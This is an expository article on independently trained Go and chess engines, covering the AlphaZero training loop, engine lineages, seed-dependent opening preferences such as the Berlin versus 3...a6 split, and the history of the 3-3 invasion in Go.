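# Convergence of Independently Trained Go and Chess Engines: Shared Strategies and Shared Blind Spots

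## How self-play engines learn, and how independent they are

Many of the strongest Go and chess engines, the programs that play these games, have since 2017 learned by self-play. A program starts with random moves and trains on games it plays against itself, with the result of each game as the only feedback. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced this form of reinforcement learning (training from reward) with AlphaGo Zero for Go, and in the same year extended it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero. Volunteers, companies and university groups then built their own versions. Because these systems were trained separately toward nearly the same, exactly defined goal, researchers can compare them to see which features separate training runs come to share (convergent outcomes) and which differ because of chance or design (contingent outcomes).

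Such comparisons are only as good as the independence of the programs, and several of the programs turn out to be relatives.

### The rules of the two games

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19×19 grid, and Black starts. Stones never move once placed. An empty point next to a stone along a line is a liberty. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. The opponent captures a whole group, removing it from the board, by filling its last liberty. A group "lives" if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes at once, because a stone placed in only one would have no liberties.

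Without Go's ko rule, the players could sometimes take turns capturing a single stone forever. The rule forbids a move that recreates an earlier position, so a player who wants to recapture must first play elsewhere.

A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Chinese rules, summarised in *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), each player then scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround, which is called area scoring. White also receives a bonus, called komi, for moving second. Komi is most commonly 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties. Engines in training mostly use a stricter variant, the Tromp-Taylor rules, because human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled the borders.

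In chess notation, the letters a to h name the columns from White's left, and the numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight. A pawn move has no piece letter, "x" marks a capture, and "0-0" means castling on the king's side. So "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 Nf6" means that both sides advanced the pawn in front of the king two squares, then White brought out a knight and a bishop while Black answered with both knights. Human players call this position the Berlin Defence, and AlphaZero reached it as Black against the chess engine Stockfish in 2017. The first phase of a game is called the opening, and common openings have gained names over centuries of play. Go players call the opening over the whole board fuseki and a standard sequence in one corner joseki.

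### The training loop

At the centre of an AlphaZero-type engine is a neural network $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. It takes a position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$, called the policy prior, gives each move a probability before any look-ahead. The number $v$ estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The original AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks. AlphaGo Zero merged them into one network with two outputs, which are still called policy and value. Each training run starts with random weights, determined by a number called the seed.

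The engine does not simply play the move with the highest prior. It first runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a look-ahead that the network guides. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, give the rule. Each simulation walks down from the current position, and at every position it takes the move $a$ with the largest value of

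$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, $P$ is the prior, $N$ counts how often the search has tried the move, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. At first the choice of move depends mostly on the prior, but as visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mostly on $Q$. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search adds that evaluation to the averages along the path. AlphaGo Zero did this 1,600 times per move in training, and AlphaZero did it 800 times.

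The visit counts $N(s,a)$ are then converted into new move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, with $\pi_a$ proportional to $N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$. A lower temperature $\tau$ gives more weight to the most-visited move. These probabilities usually favor much stronger moves than the prior does. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

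The program plays both sides of a game this way. In AlphaGo Zero, the first 30 moves were drawn at random from the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and after that the program always played the most-visited move. Random noise made up a quarter of the prior at the root of each search, so that any legal move had some chance of being searched. When the game ends, the rules determine the outcome $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1 from the point of view of the player to move in each stored position.

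Retraining closes the loop. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, adjust $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes errors in predicting the game's result. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the prior $\mathbf{p}$ matches the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The third penalizes large weights, and $c$ sets the strength of that penalty.

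Suppose a position offers three moves, the network gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and it forecasts $v = 0.1$. The search returns probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the player to move goes on to win, so $z = 1$. The first term is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The second is about 1.14, and it would fall to about 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. Gradient descent (small repeated steps that lower the loss) therefore raises both the forecast and the probability of the second move. The updated network plays the next games, its searches start from a better prior, and the cycle repeats. In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. In its chess run, AlphaZero played 44 million in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

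The self-play loop differs slightly between engines. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games before it could generate training data. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights.

Chance enters the self-play loop through the initial weights, the noise, the sampled opening moves and the random batches of training positions, all of which vary with the seed. The programs also start with some built-in knowledge. DeepMind supplied the rules, including the legal moves, and a network whose layout matches the grid of the board. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that the rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. Programs that use the same design share these biases.

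### One value, several best moves

Game theory gives every position in such a game an exact worth, the minimax value. Write $v^*(s)$ for the result that the player to move can force against perfect replies. At the end of the game $v^*$ is just the result. Everywhere else

$$v^*(s) = \max_a \,\bigl[-v^*(s_a)\bigr]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is there because the opponent is then on the move, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. Since the games are finite, one can work backwards from the final positions, and the calculation gives exactly one number for each position. The optimal moves are the ones that achieve it:

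$$A^*(s) = \{a : -v^*(s_a) = v^*(s)\}$$

This set can have more than one member. Suppose a Go position near the end of the game has three sensible moves. With perfect play afterwards, move A wins by 8.5 points, move B wins by half a point and move C loses. The opponent's values after the three moves are −1, −1 and +1, so $v^*(s) = \max(1, 1, -1) = 1$ and $A^*(s)$ contains both A and B. Two flawless programs would both evaluate the position as won, but one could choose A and the other B.

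In *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) complain that programs of the AlphaGo Zero type choose "suboptimal moves" when ahead and often win by a small margin. Those moves are suboptimal only if points matter as well as winning.

Changing the reward can break the tie between moves A and B under AlphaZero's objective. KataGo, an open-source Go engine by David Wu, mainly maximises wins but adds a small reward for score. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) gives the formula for this extra term, an arctangent curve that flattens out for large margins. With the term's weight at its initial 0.5 and the curve centred on an even score, move A is worth about 1.13 in total and move B about 1.01, so KataGo's objective favours A.

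When two moves are equal in value, the training loop does little to favor either. Wu points out that the selection formula then spreads visits roughly in proportion to the prior. The search therefore more or less reproduces the network's existing preference, and the loss does not push the network to change it. Noise at the root pulls weakly toward an even split, but a preference that arose by chance from the random seed can probably still last.

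Networks should be more likely to converge on the value of a position. However, a network's $v$ estimates how its own imperfect games turn out, and it would equal the true value $v^*$ only if both sides played perfectly. On small boards, the estimate can be checked against the true value. For 7×7 Go, the fair komi, the bonus at which both sides can force a draw, is known to be 9 points, and Morandin and colleagues expected their network's estimate for the empty board to settle there. Nobody has a comparable figure for the full 19×19 board. For chess, the common belief is that perfect play leads to a draw.

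### The engines and their family ties

DeepMind published the method but not the code or the trained weights. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) describes how outsiders reimplemented the method from the papers, filling gaps as they went. Tian and colleagues list several settings that the DeepMind papers leave open, including the exploration constant $c_{\text{puct}}$, which they set to 1.5 for their own engine. Wu set it to 1.1 for KataGo.

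ELF OpenGo, the engine of Tian and colleagues, came from Facebook. Leela Zero, which Gian-Carlo Pascutto started, spread the work over volunteers' computers, and MiniGo is another open reproduction. SAI is a fork of Leela Zero, meaning its programmers started from a copy of the code, and Pascutto co-wrote the 2018 SAI paper. Golaxy and FineArt are proprietary Go programs whose makers have disclosed little about them.

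Leela Zero inspired a chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, and volunteers again generated the games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page, the engine's developers switched in 2022 from convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, to transformers, which underlie large language models.

Stockfish comes from an older tradition. Version 8, which AlphaZero played in 2017, scored positions with a formula built from handcrafted features such as king safety and pawn structure, and it searched with alpha-beta, an efficient form of minimax. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) contrasts minimax, which tries every move because a harmless-looking one may lead to an attack, with MCTS, which samples moves and deliberately misses some. Alpha-beta skips only branches that provably cannot change the result, although Stockfish adds riskier shortcuts.

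The table sets out what the most informative pairs have in common.

| Pair | Rules and reward | Algorithm | Architecture | Code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | Same in Go | Same loop; AlphaZero drops the 55% test and the use of symmetry | Same type of residual network | Same laboratory, unpublished | Separate |
| AlphaGo Zero, MiniGo | Same | MiniGo follows the published method | Similar, with later additions in MiniGo | Separate | Separate |
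| AlphaZero, ELF OpenGo | Same in Go | Reimplementation, with some settings guessed | Same size (20 blocks, 256 filters) | Separate | Separate |
| ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero | Same | Same family | Compatible: one engine can run the other's network | Separate | Leela Zero used some ELF data |
| Leela Zero, SAI (2018) | Win or loss, but SAI varies komi and uses a 7×7 board | Same family; SAI also starts games from mid-game positions | SAI replaces the value output with two numbers | SAI is a fork | Separate |
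| Leela Zero, KataGo | KataGo adds a score reward and varies rules, komi and board size | Same family, with many changes | KataGo adds whole-board layers and Go-specific inputs | Separate, with borrowed ideas | Separate |
| Golaxy, FineArt | Both play Go; rewards undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Proprietary | Undisclosed |
| AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero | Same in chess | Same family | Both convolutional at first; Leela later a transformer | Separate | Separate |
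| Leela Chess Zero, Stockfish 8 | Same game; no self-play reward in Stockfish 8 | MCTS against alpha-beta | Neural network against handcrafted formula | Separate | Separate; later Stockfish versions reportedly use Leela data |

Two programs trained separately are not necessarily independent. Leela Zero is the clearest example. Tian and Zitnick (2018) announced in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that their engine had beaten Leela Zero by 198 games to 2, and they hoped that releasing it would benefit projects like Leela Zero. Wu reports that Leela Zero at various points trained on data from the stronger ELF networks, and thinks this probably made it learn faster. If the two programs now favour the same corner sequence, Leela Zero may have learned it from ELF's games, so the sequence should not be counted as two separate discoveries.

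The same worry may apply in chess. Stockfish's developers later added a neural network, reportedly trained in part on Leela Chess Zero's data. If so, agreement between a modern Stockfish and Leela is weaker evidence of independent convergence than agreement between Stockfish 8 and Leela would have been.

Training runs can also depend on one another without sharing games. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from random weights, once for about three days and once for about 40. But Silver and colleagues tuned the longer run's search settings using the network from the shorter one. KataGo didn't learn from Leela Zero's games, but Wu adopted Leela Zero's rule for scoring untried moves and a smoothing step from SAI.

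Tanksley and Wunsch argue that rebuilding a method without the original code confirms it more convincingly than rerunning that code. That seems right as a test of whether the method works. A rebuild is weaker evidence of convergence, because a faithful rebuild keeps the original's design, and a feature that all the rebuilds share could come from that design as easily as from the game. Repeated runs of one program with different seeds isolate the effect of chance. Runs with different algorithms test whether a feature survives a change of method, so QZero, a later Go program with a different learning algorithm, is a useful addition.

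Ideally researchers would have dozens of runs of both kinds, but each run takes a lot of computing. By Wu's estimates, AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 years of computing on a single Google chip, and ELF OpenGo's took about 74 years on a single graphics processor. KataGo needed only 1.4 years on a graphics processor, but that is still a lot for a repeat run that nobody expects to play better. Most of the evidence in Go therefore comes from comparing whole engines, which differ both in design and by chance.

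### Strength, moves, concepts and errors

"The engines converge" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

Playing strength is the easiest property to measure and the one that training targets most directly, but a single rating can mislead. Tian and colleagues found that a rating based only on games between successive versions of ELF OpenGo kept rising during a stretch of training when a broader comparison showed the program getting worse. Ratings also hide non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A.

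Programs can match each other's results while choosing different moves. The AlphaGo Zero team trained a second network, with the same architecture, to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Facebook AI (2019) found that, in a single run, ELF OpenGo's ability to predict professionals' moves levelled off in the first tenth of training while its strength kept increasing. A comparison of moves should also state the number of visits, meaning how many positions the search examined per move, because a network's prior (its move preferences before any search) can favour a different move from the one it chooses after a long search. Two engines may disagree in their priors but agree after searching.

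Internal concepts are harder to identify. Researchers usually train a concept probe, a simple model trained to detect a human idea such as "the king is in danger" from the network's activations. Two networks might play the same move because of different internal features, or encode the same feature but weigh it differently. Programmers also build some concepts in by hand. KataGo receives liberties and ladders (zigzag chases across the board) as inputs, so finding them inside its network is weak evidence that self-play discovers them.

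*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that human players used the same trick to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and SAI. A shared blind spot, meaning a class of positions that otherwise strong engines systematically misjudge, needs a different explanation from a shared good move. If a position has only one winning move, strong programs will tend to find it even if they have no shared origin. But the training objective does not reward mistakes, so when several engines make the same one, the cause must lie in the type of network, the search, borrowed data, or positions that self-play of any kind seldom reaches.

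The search is a plausible cause of the engines' blind spots because search methods vary in how they handle the network's misjudgements. Silver and colleagues argue in the AlphaZero paper that MCTS averages over many evaluations, so individual errors tend to cancel, whereas alpha-beta carries the largest error up to the root. But averaging helps only if the errors are unrelated. If the network misjudges nearly every position in a line of play in the same direction, the average will be wrong too.

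## Chess openings in four AlphaZero training runs

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) compares the openings that AlphaZero came to favour when DeepMind trained it from three different random seeds. For one well-known position, the paper adds a fourth run. The rules, reward and design stayed the same, so any difference between the finished networks is due to chance. Each run lasted a million training steps, and at each step the program adjusted its weights using 4,096 positions from recent self-play games.

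The team gave the network a position and read its policy prior without running a search. A search could lead to a different move, but a fully trained network's prior roughly summarizes what the search picked in similar positions during self-play.

### How the standard openings appear

A network with random weights gives every legal move about the same probability, and for the first 25,000 training steps the probabilities of opening moves hardly change. Then 1. e4 and 1. d4, long the two main first moves in human chess, gain most of their probability within about 30,000 steps. For 1. e4 this takes only about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run. After 1. e4 e5, the network briefly favours 2. d4, then switches to 2. Nf3, the standard human move. Black's replies to 1. e4 also narrow. Four of the 20 legal replies, the pawn moves to c5, c6, e5 and e6, together start with 20% of the probability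 and reach 80% by step 60,000.

McGrath and colleagues think the timing is not a coincidence, because at about the same time, or just before, the network learns what the pieces are worth and starts to factor in their mobility.

At this point the familiar openings were in place, but the program was still far from its full strength and had a lot to learn about the positions they lead to. The team played saved versions from a single run against each other, 100 games per pairing. The version from step 32,000 won every game against the one from step 16,000. The version from step 64,000 beat the one from step 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, but lost to the one from step 128,000 by 52 wins to 8.

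### First moves, in machines and in people

To measure how far the choice of first move had narrowed, the team used entropy, a number that is zero when one move is certain and largest when all moves are equally likely. For move probabilities $p_a$ it is

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

in bits, and $2^H$ is the number of equally likely moves that would be just as hard to predict. White has 20 legal first moves, so an untrained network starts at $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$ bits. After a million steps the three runs had reached 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, according to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an earlier version of the same paper. That is equivalent to a free choice among roughly seven or eight moves.

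Human players, by contrast, varied their first moves more over time. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, White opened with 1. e4 so often that the entropy of the first move was only 0.33 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century, after 1. d4, 1. c4 and 1. Nf3 had gained acceptance, the entropy in top-level play had reached 1.87 bits, or about 3.7 moves.

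McGrath and colleagues leave the reason for the contrast open, but note that the human record mostly contains the collective knowledge of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's record includes its own beginner games and follows a single evolving strategy. Much of the contrast also seems to follow from the starting point, because a network that begins by treating all 20 first moves alike can only narrow its choices.

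AlphaZero finishes training with a wider choice of opening moves than modern grandmasters, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The human figure counts moves played in serious games. AlphaZero's prior learned from fast games with deliberate randomness added for exploration, which probably explains some of its spread. For the same reason, the authors caution against reading too much into the strong preference for 1. d4 that appears late in training.

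The three runs with similar entropies could still have different repertoires. A network that usually opens with 1. d4 could have exactly the same entropy as one that usually opens with 1. e4. Finding out whether the runs agree requires looking at particular moves.

### Two replies to the Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. White's bishop attacks the knight that protects Black's pawn on e5. Black has two main replies. Black can play 3...a6, attacking the bishop with a pawn, and the bishop then has to retreat or take the knight. In the Berlin Defence, 3...Nf6, Black ignores the bishop and attacks White's pawn on e4.

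For many years theorists considered the Berlin slightly worse. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the paper's authors, made it respectable at the top level, and many players now consider the two replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues chose the position to find out whether repeated training would give a stable preference between lines that people regard as equivalent.

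It did not. These are the priors after a million steps, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 | All other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

Two runs settled on the Berlin and two on 3...a6, each by a wide margin. Suppose two networks each pick a reply at random according to their own priors, $p$ and $q$. The chance that they pick the same one is

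$$\Pr(\text{same reply}) = \sum_a p_a q_a$$

The probability that runs 2 and 3, which both favour the Berlin, choose the same move is $0.928 \times 0.889 + 0.020 \times 0.046 + 0.008 \times 0.013$, or about 83%. For runs 1 and 2, which favour different moves, it is $0.055 \times 0.928 + 0.892 \times 0.020 + 0.007 \times 0.008$, or about 7%. It is between 9% and 11% for the other three pairs that favour different moves, and 77% for the two runs that favour 3...a6. The rare moves in the last column could add at most 0.3 percentage points to any of these figures. Averaged over all six pairs, two separately trained networks choose the same move about 33% of the time, while two picks from the same network match about 80% of the time.

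The average of the four priors is 49% for the Berlin and 45% for 3...a6, which is close to the modern human verdict, but none of the four networks is so evenly split. Each run developed a strong preference early and kept it, though McGrath and colleagues remark that one might have expected a more even split within each network, given how varied AlphaZero's first moves are. In the run whose history they plot in detail, the Berlin became the preferred move after about 100,000 steps, a tenth of the way through training.

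The paper interprets the split as support for the human opinion that neither move gives a definitive advantage. This is reasonable, because if 3...a6 lost by force or made Black's game clearly harder, the searches would keep finding better results with other moves, and two of the four runs probably wouldn't have stayed with it for hundreds of thousands of steps. But one move could still be slightly better. Once a network strongly prefers one reply, its self-play games contain few examples of the other, so it has little chance to discover that it plays the neglected line badly. The split is therefore consistent with the moves being exactly equal, but also with two of the runs having settled on a slightly weaker move. Long searches of both replies with each of the four networks would help to separate these explanations, but the paper covers only the networks' priors.

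Four runs are enough to show that both outcomes happen, but too few to estimate how often with any precision. Two of the four ended up with the Berlin, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93% for the share of runs that would do so. All four used the same tuned configuration, so they don't show whether a larger network or more exploration would change the odds. The Ruy Lopez is also a hand-picked case. McGrath and colleagues report "many cases" of unstable preferences but describe only this one in detail, and they picked it because people already thought the moves were equal.

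Even so, the result is a reason for caution about earlier work that treated one network's preferences as facts about chess. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained AlphaZero on ordinary chess and nine variants, including chess without castling, to see how the rules affect play. In ordinary chess their network strongly preferred the Berlin after 1. e4, and they described it as a nearly forcing way for Black to equalise. They also estimated how many continuations the prior treats as plausible over the next 20 moves, counting each side's moves separately. The estimate was equivalent to about 20 billion equally likely sequences after 1. e4 and 6.75 trillion, over 300 times as many, after 1. Nf3. In chess without castling, where White's main answer to the Berlin is illegal, the figure after 1. e4 rose to 810 billion.

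Tomašev and colleagues appear to have trained one network per set of rules. If their run for ordinary chess had settled on 3...a6, the number of plausible continuations after 1. e4 might have been quite different, and so might the comparison with the variant. (Their network may even be one of the four in the later study, which shares several authors and used the same training length and batch size.)

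### What other engines play

Evidence from outside DeepMind points more toward the Berlin. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler let several engines analyse the starting position for a very long time. In *Stockfish's Opening Repertoire* (2022), he found that a July 2022 version of Stockfish, which by then used a neural network, gave the Berlin as best play for both sides. Two other engines with neural networks, Komodo Dragon and Koivisto, did the same, and all three reached the same position after Black's 13th move before they diverged.

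Leela Chess Zero also seems to favor the Berlin. In the TalkChess forum post *Ruy Lopez Berlin as the best defense against 1.e4*, Nay Lin Tun ran Stockfish and a Leela network from the T60 series for a minute each, and both chose the Berlin. A user in the Chess.com thread *Opening Choice by Leela* reports the same reply from T60. These are informal checks by individual users, but they are consistent with the Berlin games that AlphaZero played in 2017.

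Search is one possible reason why so many engines agree on the Berlin, a move that split DeepMind's four runs evenly. Komodo Dragon examined over 700 billion positions for its answer, whereas McGrath and colleagues used no search. If the Berlin is slightly better, a search of that size might find the difference and overrule a prior that favours 3...a6. Sadler attributes the agreement to style, saying that engines with neural networks try to remove White's initiative as quickly as possible, which the Berlin does by capturing a central pawn and forcing exchanges.

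The engines are also not independent. Stockfish's developers confirm in their announcement of version 18 that they train its networks on Leela's evaluations of over 100 billion positions. This training may also explain a change in Stockfish's choice in another opening. After 1. d4 Nf6 2. c4 e6 3. Nf3, Stockfish 8, which used a handcrafted evaluation, favoured 3...b6, the Queen's Indian. The 2022 version preferred 3...d5, heading for the Ragozin, which Sadler calls AlphaZero's favourite. Stockfish may instead have found 3...d5 because its own evaluation had improved, and the opening choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

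When the engines disagree, the differences in evaluation are tiny. After 1. d4 Nf6, Komodo Dragon ranks the London System, a quiet setup with an early Bf4, above 2. c4, Stockfish's choice. In a companion article, *Komodo Dragon's Opening Repertoire* (2022), Sadler cautions that an engine's first and second choices often differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 pawns after billions of positions, and that repeating the test might change their order. Rankings also change between versions of the same engine. In 2022 Stockfish's top first move was 1. e4. More recently, a user in the Lichess thread *Stockfish 18 is here!* posted a search of 5.5 billion positions that ranked 1. Nf3 first, with an advantage of 0.21 pawns. Its main line reached the Ragozin by a different order of moves.

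### Many moves that all draw

These margins are small because, at this level, the opening is close to a draw whatever either side does. Tomašev and colleagues measured White's score in AlphaZero's games against itself, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. White scored 54.1% at the end of training, 51.8% with one second per move and 50.8% with one minute per move. Draws became more common as thinking time grew. If perfect play leads to a draw, every move that keeps the draw is optimal.

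TCEC, the Top Chess Engine Championship, gives the engines in its final prepared openings that strongly favour one side, because balanced ones produce too few wins. The final of its 20th season, between Stockfish and Leela, went from the most balanced openings to the least balanced. The engines drew 28 of the first 30 games, according to *Season 20 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2021), while the last 10 games produced six wins. Stockfish once beat Leela from the normal starting position, in a bonus game, but a poster in *SF beats Lc0 from start position!* (2025) says this was because Leela had apparently run out of memory and was choosing moves from its prior with almost no search.

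The set of drawing moves may extend well beyond the moves engines normally play. Tomašev and colleagues tested the King's Gambit, an old attacking opening in which White offers a pawn on the second move. Black had a substantial advantage in fast games, but most games in a preliminary test with more thinking time ended in draws. The King's Gambit may therefore be as optimal, in the strict sense, as 2. Nf3. Self-play still leads engines to avoid it because players make mistakes in training games, and White's mistakes do more harm in this opening. In the Ruy Lopez, no such difference between replies was large enough to lead all four runs to the same one.

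## Corner openings in AlphaGo Zero, Leela Zero, KataGo and QZero

A game of Go usually starts in the corners, where the edges of the board help enclose territory. Players have collected many joseki, corner sequences they regard as fair to both sides. As with the Ruy Lopez in chess, there are often several replies of similar value, and separately trained programs may or may not settle on the same one. The evidence in Go is messier than the evidence from DeepMind's four chess runs because it mostly comes from comparing whole engines, and hobbyists collected much of it.

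Players name a corner point by its distance from the two nearest edges. The 4-4 point is on the fourth line from both edges, and the 3-3 point is one step diagonally closer to the corner. Whole-board coordinates use letters for columns, starting from the left, and numbers for rows, starting from the bottom, so the 4-4 point in the bottom-left corner is D4.

### The early 3-3 invasion

Suppose White has a stone on D4 and the rest of the corner is empty. Black can invade underneath it at C3, the 3-3 point. The traditional sequence then goes as follows:

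1. White blocks at D3, which keeps Black off the bottom side.
2. Black extends to C4, and White blocks again at C5. This is a hane, a move that bends around the end of the opponent's line of stones.
3. Black answers with a hane at B5, and White extends to C6.
4. Black plays D2 and White stops the advance at E2. Black connects at C2, and White plays F3 to guard the gap at E3.

Black now has the corner and the next move, while White has a solid wall facing the rest of the board. The wall's effect, which Go players call influence, is worth most when the board is still empty, so professionals thought the invasion a poor choice early in the game. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes how DeepMind's program instead left out step 4. Black's corner is then a little less secure, but Black can still escape along the left side or finish the sequence later, and White's wall is weaker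 without the stones at E2 and F3.

Resigning in Sente's *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021), an article on a Go strategy blog, explains why this is sound. Even if White plays first in the corner, Black can still make a living group there, so the extra moves gain Black very little. Skipping them also leaves a weak point at D5, where Black may later cut White's stones apart.

Once Black plays this way, White's extension to C6 looks too slow, and it has largely disappeared from top-level openings. White's two main alternatives are the double hane, a second bend at B6, and answering C4 with the quieter D5. After the double hane, White gets the corner back, while Black captures a stone on the outside and keeps the next move. A follow-up article by Resigning in Sente (2021) reports that the choice between them makes little difference to an engine's estimate of the winner in the first moves of a game.

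Human players soon copied the engines. The forum post *The Twenty Most Popular Current (2019) Joseki* (2019) ranks versions of the 3-3 invasion first through fourth, and the most common appears in about one game in three. Agreement between engines and today's professionals is therefore not evidence that they discovered the same moves independently.

### What AlphaGo Zero rediscovered and dropped

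Unlike the AlphaGo that Baker and Fan describe, AlphaGo Zero did not start from human games, so any human joseki it played was a rediscovery. Silver and colleagues searched the self-play games of its three-day run for five sequences common among professionals, including the small avalanche and the "attach and draw back", and found all five. They report when each sequence first occurred, which is weak evidence that the program favoured it, because millions of games with randomised openings will contain many sequences that the program doesn't rate highly.

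The corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero played most often are better evidence. After 10 hours of training, the most frequent one was weak. At 47 hours, it was a 3-3 invasion in a form that professionals also played. The program later dropped that form for a variation that was new to human players. Similarly, the chess networks briefly favoured 2. d4 before switching to 2. Nf3.

### Leela Zero's pattern history

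Leela Zero's volunteers published their training games, which made a more detailed history possible. 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* (2018), a hobbyist's analysis, took up to 1,000 games from each of about 110 versions of the program. It extracted every 9×9 corner containing two to 12 stones, treated rotations, reflections and colour swaps as the same pattern, and counted how often each pattern appeared.

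In 361points' *Patterns With One Stone Of Each Color*, the most frequent pattern overall was a 4-4 stone with an enemy stone at 3-3. It was very rare in the first third of the versions, then suddenly became popular, and in one version it made up about 5% of all corner patterns. The count ignores the order of moves, but the author thinks most cases were invasions. The standard human approach to a 4-4 stone, a knight's move away on the outside, ranked only fourth.

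This looks like real convergence with AlphaGo Zero. The two programs shared a published method but no games. Leela Zero later trained on some ELF OpenGo data, but these versions date from March 2018 or earlier, before Facebook released ELF in May.

The programs agree less about what should follow the invasion. 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version* compares two replies to it. The simple hane appeared about a third of the way through the version history, peaked at about two thirds and then declined. A knight's-move reply, which AlphaGo preferred, became popular only at about three quarters. In the latest version in the data, the hane was still the seventh most common pattern and the knight's move the 24th. The author expected the hane to disappear if Leela Zero was going to agree with AlphaGo.

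An earlier analysis of the same program shows that such forecasts are risky. In *Patterns across various versions of LeelaZero training*, sorin (2018) followed the invasion to its tenth stone through 46 versions. Leela Zero first played the old textbook ending, then what sorin called the AlphaGo style, in which the invader crawls one step further along the second line, and after that the double hane. sorin predicted that the program would return to the crawl as it got stronger. Another user objected that the crawl didn't occur in any of AlphaGo Zero's published games. sorin checked the games between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master and found that only Master had played it.

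Master had the same network architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started from human games and it used some handcrafted inputs. These two closely related programs from the same laboratory played the same invasion but finished it differently. Another user in the thread, Bill Spight, suspected path dependence. Leela Zero had tried other moves before returning to the double hane, which human players already knew.

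The MiniGo developers' notes, *Results*, report that in a full-board training run from December 2017 to January 2018, nearly every version favored only the 3-3 point for its opening move. A user in the forum thread *The AI revolution and the 3-3 opening point*, started by Knotwilg (2019), remarks that other engines invade at 3-3 but do not normally open there. The MiniGo team had found a serious bug in the network code that affected roughly the first 50 to 100 versions, and they wondered whether it had left the program with a preference that the exploration noise was too weak to break. They never confirmed this, but a training loop that mostly reproduces its own preferences would be expected to preserve the effects of an early accident.

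### KataGo, and a measurement nobody has made

There is little information about KataGo's current corner play on the full board. A user in the thread *KataGo 7 komi self-play games* reported that the latest version at the time played fewer 3-3 invasions than Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The explanation given was a misreading of the flying knife, a notoriously complicated line that can follow the invasion. If that is right, the difference came from a tactical error rather than a judgement about corners and influence, and further training could remove it.

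In another thread, *Leela Zero Opening Gospel*, a user compared KataGo with DeepMind's AlphaGo teaching tool on one early position. The main lines differed slightly. AlphaGo approached a new corner, while KataGo pressed down on a stone it had already approached. Both prioritized approaching the opponent's corners over strengthening their own. The comparison covers only this position, and the number of visits is not recorded.

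There seems to be no published figure for how often two Go engines choose the same move. The closest figures compare engines with people. Silver and colleagues tested networks on positions from professional games. The networks from AlphaGo Zero's three-day and 40-day runs chose the professional's move in 49.0% and 51.3% of positions, and the network trained to imitate human players chose it in 54.3%.

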